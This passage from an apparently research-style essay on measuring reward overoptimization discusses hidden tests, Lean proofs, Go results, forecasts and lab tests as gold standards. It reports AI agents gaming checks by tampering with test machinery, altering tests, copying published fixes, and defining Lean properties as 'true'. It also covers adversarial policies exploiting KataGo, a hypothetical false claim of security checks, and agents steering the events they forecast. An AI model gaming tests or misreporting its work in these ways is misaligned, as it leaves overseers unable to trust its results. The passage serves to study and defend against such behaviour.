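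Hidden tests do not catch an agent that copies the original developers' fix, because the fix is correct. A maintainer would approve it too, but it would be wrong to conclude that the agent could have written it. In its 2025 study, METR found that several agents had located the human solution online, and it excluded those runs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

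In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team at Alibaba measured how common such behavior is in training by reviewing the full record of commands from a Qwen model's attempts at coding tasks. The team had already cut off network access where a task didn't need it and removed later changes from the projects' histories.

| Behavior | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
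| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Tampering with the test machinery | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Altering the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Fitting code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Most shortcuts were correlated with a lower pass rate. The likely reasons are that the precautions worked and that models try shortcuts when they are stuck, but correlations cannot separate the two. Retrieving the solution was the clear exception. Training with a filter for faulty tasks and a monitor for shortcuts cut passes obtained by hacking from 28.57 to 0.56 percent across three versions of SWE-bench, while clean passes rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent. If the two kinds add up to the overall pass rate, it fell from about 69 to 61 percent even though the model became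 better at the task, so the test score alone would have suggested that the filter and monitor had failed.

The monitor makes errors, and an attempted shortcut may not succeed. *FrogNano* (2026), which studies a 4B coding agent, therefore records separately whether the agent tried a shortcut and whether the shortcut could have changed its reward. Weakening a graded test counts as an attempt but cannot change the reward, because the grading system replaces the edited file before running the tests.

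### Using tests as gold

A study could adapt the original overoptimization design by replacing the gold model with tests. The proxy would be a set of visible tests, or a reward model trained on their results, and the gold score would be the pass rate on hidden tests. The hidden tests need different authors from the visible ones, or at least a different method, because neither suite would catch a failure on a case that both omit. They should test features in combination, as in SpecBench. Several independent correct solutions should pass them, because a single reference solution would not expose a test that requires one programmer's choice of names.

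Researchers must also keep results on the hidden tests out of training. If they choose a checkpoint by its hidden-test score, they have begun to optimize against those tests and need a third set for the final measurement. The Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a policy improves, so developers must keep renewing their tests. They can renew the proxy tests and leave the hidden gold tests unchanged, which keeps early and late scores comparable.

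Isolation means the policy works on a machine without the hidden tests, earlier results, the project's later history or an open network connection, and that grading happens elsewhere. It is harder to stop the policy from recalling a published fix, because no filter can remove the fix from a model that has already learned it. New, privately written tasks are therefore the best protection.

Finally, engineers should review a random sample of passing solutions from early and late in training, without knowing which is which. If they review 200 solutions from one stage, a false-pass rate of 10 percent has a margin of error of about 4 points. They should also read some failing solutions, since tests reject correct work too. METR's maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found correct work rejected on one, a far lower rate than OpenAI found among the tasks that o3 could not reliably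 solve. The Qwen Team also found many more faulty tasks among those its model never solved. The sample of failures should therefore include the hardest tasks, since those are where a strong policy can still improve.

A study built this way could answer questions that a learned gold model leaves open, such as whether the true pass rate falls while the visible one rises, how much later that happens with more visible tests, and whether larger policies reach the turning point sooner. Policy size would no longer be confounded with the evaluator's ability, because a test can confirm a solution that the test's author could not have written. The curve would still flatten once the policy passed every test, since tests do not rank two programs that both pass.

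The exploits would also differ from those in ordinary conversation, because length, flattery and confidence don't affect whether a program passes its tests. Results on tests therefore cannot predict how fast a policy learns to flatter, or whether its advice shows good judgement. They also provide little evidence about honesty. For example, an agent can submit a program that passes every hidden test, with a message falsely claiming that it checked the program for security flaws. The false claim wouldn't affect the score, because the tests only run the program.

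## Formal proofs, game results and real-world outcomes as the gold standard

Unlike a test suite, a formal proof covers every case in its statement, and a computer can check it even if nobody understands the argument. Game results and real-world outcomes don't depend on a grader's ability either, so a policy can get the right score from any of the three even if it is better than every available grader.

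### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which every definition and every step of a proof has one exact meaning. Someone writes a theorem's statement in Lean, the policy supplies a proof, and Lean expands the proof into a long chain of elementary steps. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by a fixed rule from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The result doesn't depend on how the policy found the proof or how many attempts it took.

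A proof's length and difficulty don't weaken this check. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in eleven days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group that helped build the project's platform, notes that this is more than five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main library. The only Lean code people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Anyone who understands that line and trusts the kernel can accept the result without reading the rest.

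Google DeepMind's number theory work of December 2026 is harder for human graders to check. Cogentic, a system of AI agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which concerns class groups. These groups measure how badly unique factorization into primes fails in certain number systems. The new theorem shows that the part of these groups associated with the prime 5 has an average size of exactly 2. Mathematicians had proved the corresponding result for 3 in 1971 but had not managed to prove it for 5 since, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). A referee would have to follow 191 pages of new mathematics. Cogentic also wrote the main theorems and their proofs in Lean, which verified them with no added axioms.

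This theorem's statement is much harder to read than Fermat's, which involves only whole numbers and powers. A reader has to confirm that the Lean code defines class groups correctly and averages over the right number systems. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) notes that DeepMind had not released the code by December 3, so outsiders could not yet compare the formal statements with the papers.

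### When the formal statement is wrong

The kernel checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement means what its author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set, such as a closed interval, attains its maximum. In a correct version, some point x has a value at least as high as that of every point y. If the translator swaps the order of the quantifiers, the statement becomes that for every y there is some x with a value at least as high. This is trivially true, since x can be y itself, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof of it.

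Other mistakes turn a true theorem into a false formal statement. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent translate the claim that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the agent's translation but doesn't contain the identity. Because the translated statement is false, no policy could prove it.

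Zhang's team measured how common such errors are by having an agent built on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Of these translations, 198 compiled, meaning that Lean accepted them as well-formed, but human reviewers found that at least 54 of the 198 (27 percent) did not match the original. Letting the agent see Lean's error messages raised the share that compiled by 49 percentage points, but 22 of those points came from translations that failed a check of their meaning, which resembles overoptimization with compiling as the proxy.

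Newer models make far fewer translation errors. GPT-5.2, as the judge, rejected 54 compiling translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Stronger models with access to Lean reviewed these rejections more closely, found only four real translation errors, and attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by the judge. Those four are about 1 percent of the two models' compiling translations. The true rate may be higher, because the review misses about one error in six and nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. Opus 5.5 also helped review its own work. But the judge certainly made some mistakes, because Lean proved that nine pairs of translations with different grades were logically equivalent.

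The translators had become too good for their judge's rejections to be reliable. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10 percent of good translations and wrongly accepts 10 percent of bad ones. If 30 percent of the translations are bad, 79 percent of its rejections are correct, but if only 1 percent are bad, that falls to 8 percent, even though the judge's error rates haven't changed.

#### Translating the proof as well

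Translating a written proof into Lean can also change its meaning. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs step by step. Experts judged that it had changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. A common cause was a small error in the student's proof, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, that kept the Lean version from compiling. The system revised its translation until it compiled, which fixed the student's error. *FaithformBench* (2026) calls this silent correction. It is a serious fault in a gold standard because it can make a wrong proof pass.

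Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof it accompanies. They also show that no program can resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose in every case, so none can guarantee a faithful translation. A Lean proof of a correct statement still establishes the theorem whatever the written version contains, but a passing Lean proof is weak evidence about a separate written argument.

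An overoptimization study can avoid most of this trouble by fixing the formal statements in advance and having the policy write its proofs directly in Lean. Experts then need to review only the statements, once, before training. They still have to be careful, because *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that some formal statements in an established benchmark had missing parts or extra assumptions that made the problems easier.

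### Proofs from an untrusted policy

If the policy can edit the statement or its definitions, it can pass without proving anything. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports that this happened during the development of an automatic translator, where each new safeguard stopped one failure but missed the next. At first, an empty file compiled. After the developers required a definition, the system defined a mathematical property as simply "true". Later versions left out the theorem, hid an unfinished placeholder inside a definition, or proved only half of a two-way claim.

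Better tools start from a statement that the policy cannot change. One called comparator checks that an untrusted proof proves exactly the trusted statement, and rejects any axiom not on an approved list. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems uses it to check submissions automatically. Anthropic rechecked the Fermat proof with both comparator and nanoda, a separately written kernel. A second kernel is useful because kernels can have bugs too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on interpreting such claims, mentions a bug found in Lean this year that affected its soundness, the guarantee that it accepts only valid proofs. A policy under strong optimization might find such a bug, but its invalid proof would have to pass both kernels.

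These tools can't help if nobody has written down the intended statement. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, some with Lean code. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Xena's estimate that in about 38 of 290 cases, or 13 percent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of the papers claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, told Quanta Magazine, for *Transformation*, that human experts have to read the code to confirm that it matches the paper. Checking proofs in Lean still appears to help. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of them included Lean code.

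The kernel also doesn't measure how clear or interesting a proof is. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that mathematics advances when people read, criticize and absorb proofs, and that large numbers of unreadable proofs use up the attention this requires. This is a good reason not to measure mathematical progress by the number of checked theorems. It is a weaker objection to using the kernel in an overoptimization study, where the question is whether a proof is correct, though such a study would not show whether the proofs were becoming easier or harder to read.

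Finding proofs this way can be cheap. The Decoder reports that AlphaProof Nexus, another DeepMind system, solved decades-old problems for a few hundred dollars. The main expense is the time experts spend writing and reviewing statements. The method works for mathematics and for software whose required behavior someone can specify exactly, but not for summaries, stories or advice.

### Game results and an engine's opinion

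The result of a game of Go is exact, because fixed rules determine who has won. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, uses a neural network to propose moves and estimate each side's chance of winning, then refines both by searching ahead. The estimated chance of winning is a learned score, like a gold model's, but researchers can compare it with the game's actual result.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained policies to beat KataGo. The policies learned by playing a frozen copy of KataGo, rather than by playing themselves as Go programs ordinarily do, and could query its network to predict its replies. Training the first policy used only 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the policy won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo did not search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the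 game.

In a sample of 250 of these games, KataGo won 1.2 percent, but after its final move in every game, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent. On average, the network predicted a 135-point win just before KataGo lost by 86 points. The attacker's network predicted the results almost perfectly, so predicting them was not too hard for a neural network. Wang's team suspects that the positions were too different from those in KataGo's training.

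After the researchers blocked that trick, they trained a second attacker with 14 percent of KataGo's training compute. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits (search steps) per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Yet the attacker ranked only around 17 kyu, a novice level, on a public server, and it lost to a beginner on the research team.

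More search helped KataGo but didn't solve the problem. With 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games. Even when given a billion visits to find a saving move in five positions from lost games, it chose a losing move every time. Longer reasoning might also fail to correct a language model judge if that reasoning relies on the same mistaken impression.

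Other Go programs share KataGo's flaw. With no further training, the attacker beat two other superhuman programs, winning 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

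#### Attempts at defense

KataGo's developer began adding positions with such rings to its training in December 2022. By May 2023, a new version playing without search won 94 percent of games against the original attacker, according to *Early adversarial training*. After further training, the attacker won 47 percent of games against the same version playing at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two others on later versions of KataGo. The second defense was nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns improving. The third replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, in case the original design had caused the flaw. They trained new attackers against each defense.

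| Defense | KataGo's or new program's visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91 percent attacker used 6 percent as much training compute as its target, and the 81 percent attacker used less than 5 percent. The defenses made attacks harder. For example, the 81 percent attacker's win rate fell to 4 percent when its target used 4,096 visits. But the two defenses that trained on attacks worked much better against those attacks than against new ones, even when the new attack was a variation on the same ring. Retraining a gold model on a policy's known exploits could similarly leave it vulnerable to new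 ones.

#### What this means for a larger gold model

These experiments show that a policy far weaker than an evaluator can still find and exploit the evaluator's errors. KataGo became strong through ordinary games, and that strength gave it little protection in positions that such games rarely produce. A larger gold model may likewise be better at judging typical answers but still be exploitable on the ones that optimization finds.

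These attacks differ from gold exploitation in two ways. First, the attackers trained on game results, and KataGo mistakenly rated them as losing when they were about to win. A policy trained to raise KataGo's estimate would get higher estimates by playing the other side, where it could form the rings that KataGo overrates and be rated near 99 percent in games it goes on to lose. Neither paper includes such a policy. Second, the attackers trained directly against their target, whereas a policy in a synthetic study usually trains only against the proxy.

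### A study with game results as gold

Researchers could measure gold exploitation directly in Go. They could train a small value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a position, on labels from a large engine and use it as the proxy. At each turn, the policy would sample n moves and play the one leading to the position the proxy rated highest. Raising n would increase the optimization pressure, as in best-of-n sampling. The policy would play every game to the end against a fixed set of opponents.

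The researchers would then score each value of n by the large engine's average estimate of the policy's chances at move 100 and by the share of games the policy won. A conventional synthetic study would report only the first. The two scores could differ, because the engine's estimate assumes a certain quality of play from both sides, but they should rise and fall together. If the engine's estimate kept rising while the policy won fewer games, the policy would be exploiting the engine's errors. Training a second set of proxies on game results instead of the engine's labels would show how much of this exploitation came from errors the proxy had learned from the engine.

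The design could also separate how good the evaluator is from how much better it is than the policy, which the mathematics experiments with model judges could not do. Researchers can weaken a Go engine by using an earlier version or less search, so they could keep one mediocre engine as the learned gold standard and test policies ranging from much weaker to much stronger than it. If the strongest policies won more games while the engine's estimates stayed flat, the engine would have reached its competence ceiling.

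The opponents need to be varied. Beginners can beat the ring attacker, but it would look stronger than any human professional if judged only by its games against KataGo. Playing more games also makes the measured win rate more precise. At a win rate near 50 percent, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points with 400 games and about 1 point with 10,000. These games require only computing time, but the results may not carry over to tasks without fixed rules and a clear winner.

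### Resolved forecasts

Forecasting extends exact scoring to questions about politics, business and science. A policy estimates the probability of an event, and researchers wait to see whether it happens. One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The score doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the policy's reasoning convincing.

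Developers already train models on real-world outcomes, as in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu et al. (2026), describes a study in which researchers generated tens of thousands of forecasting questions from news articles and rewarded a model for accuracy and good Brier scores. It also describes FutureWorld, in which a policy gathers evidence on questions that are still open and gets its reward once the answer is known.

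A single outcome is a noisy measure of a forecast's quality. If an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, a policy that forecasts 80 percent is overconfident, but it scores better than one that forecasts 70 percent whenever the event happens. Over many such questions, the accurate policy's average Brier score is 0.21 and the overconfident policy's is 0.22, where lower is better. It takes about 320 independent questions for that difference to exceed its margin of error, and more if many of the questions depend on the same election or war. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) warns that training only on outcomes can reinforce shortcuts, because a lucky guess may be right and a well-supported forecast wrong.

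Rewarding a policy for matching prediction market prices instead of outcomes would reduce noise but add bias, a tradeoff Xu et al. note. Market prices reflect traders' opinions, so they have a competence ceiling too. A policy that forecast more accurately than the market would lose reward for disagreeing with it. Grading the reasoning by a rubric also gives faster feedback, but it requires a judge, which can make mistakes.

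The delay before outcomes are known is a bigger obstacle. Researchers can avoid it by using old questions, but the policy may have seen the answers in its training data. Xu et al. recommend testing on questions that were still open during training. In an overoptimization study, every saved version of the policy could answer the same open questions on the same day, so researchers would have to wait only once to score the whole curve.

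A policy might also influence the events it predicts. If it published a forecast that a bank would fail, customers might withdraw their money and cause the failure. The forecast would earn an excellent Brier score, but the score would no longer measure foresight. An agent with access to money or social media could have even more influence, and training on outcomes would reward it for making its forecasts come true. Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping forecasts sealed until the questions resolve, giving the policy no means to act on them, and choosing events it is unlikely to affect. They also need precise rules for resolving each question, since a vague or mistaken rule, like a mistranslated theorem, can reward the wrong answer.

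### Laboratory measurements

An experiment can test a proposal that no expert could judge in advance, such as a new molecule or material. It can also settle which of two research ideas works better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to predict the results of such comparisons. Rewarding correct predictions did not ensure good reasoning. When the researchers began with reinforcement learning alone, the model learned to exploit the reward and wrote incomplete reasoning. They solved this by first training it on examples of complete reasoning.

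A measurement can also differ from what researchers want to know. Suppose a policy designs molecules to block a protein involved in a disease, and a test detects blocking through a change in fluorescence. A molecule that is itself fluorescent might score well without blocking the protein, and strong optimization would favor such molecules if the policy could produce them. A second test that doesn't use fluorescence would catch this error, but even a molecule that does block the protein may be toxic or may not help patients. Finding out requires animal studies and clinical trials, which can take years.

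Laboratory tests are too slow and expensive to score every answer during training, so a learned model will usually remain the proxy. Researchers could test a random sample of the model's top-rated proposals from each stage of optimization, along with some from the starting policy, without telling the laboratory staff which are which. If 20 of 100 early proposals work and only 10 of 100 late ones do, the difference is barely larger than its margin of error, so a study limited to a few hundred tests could detect a large decline but would probably miss a small one.
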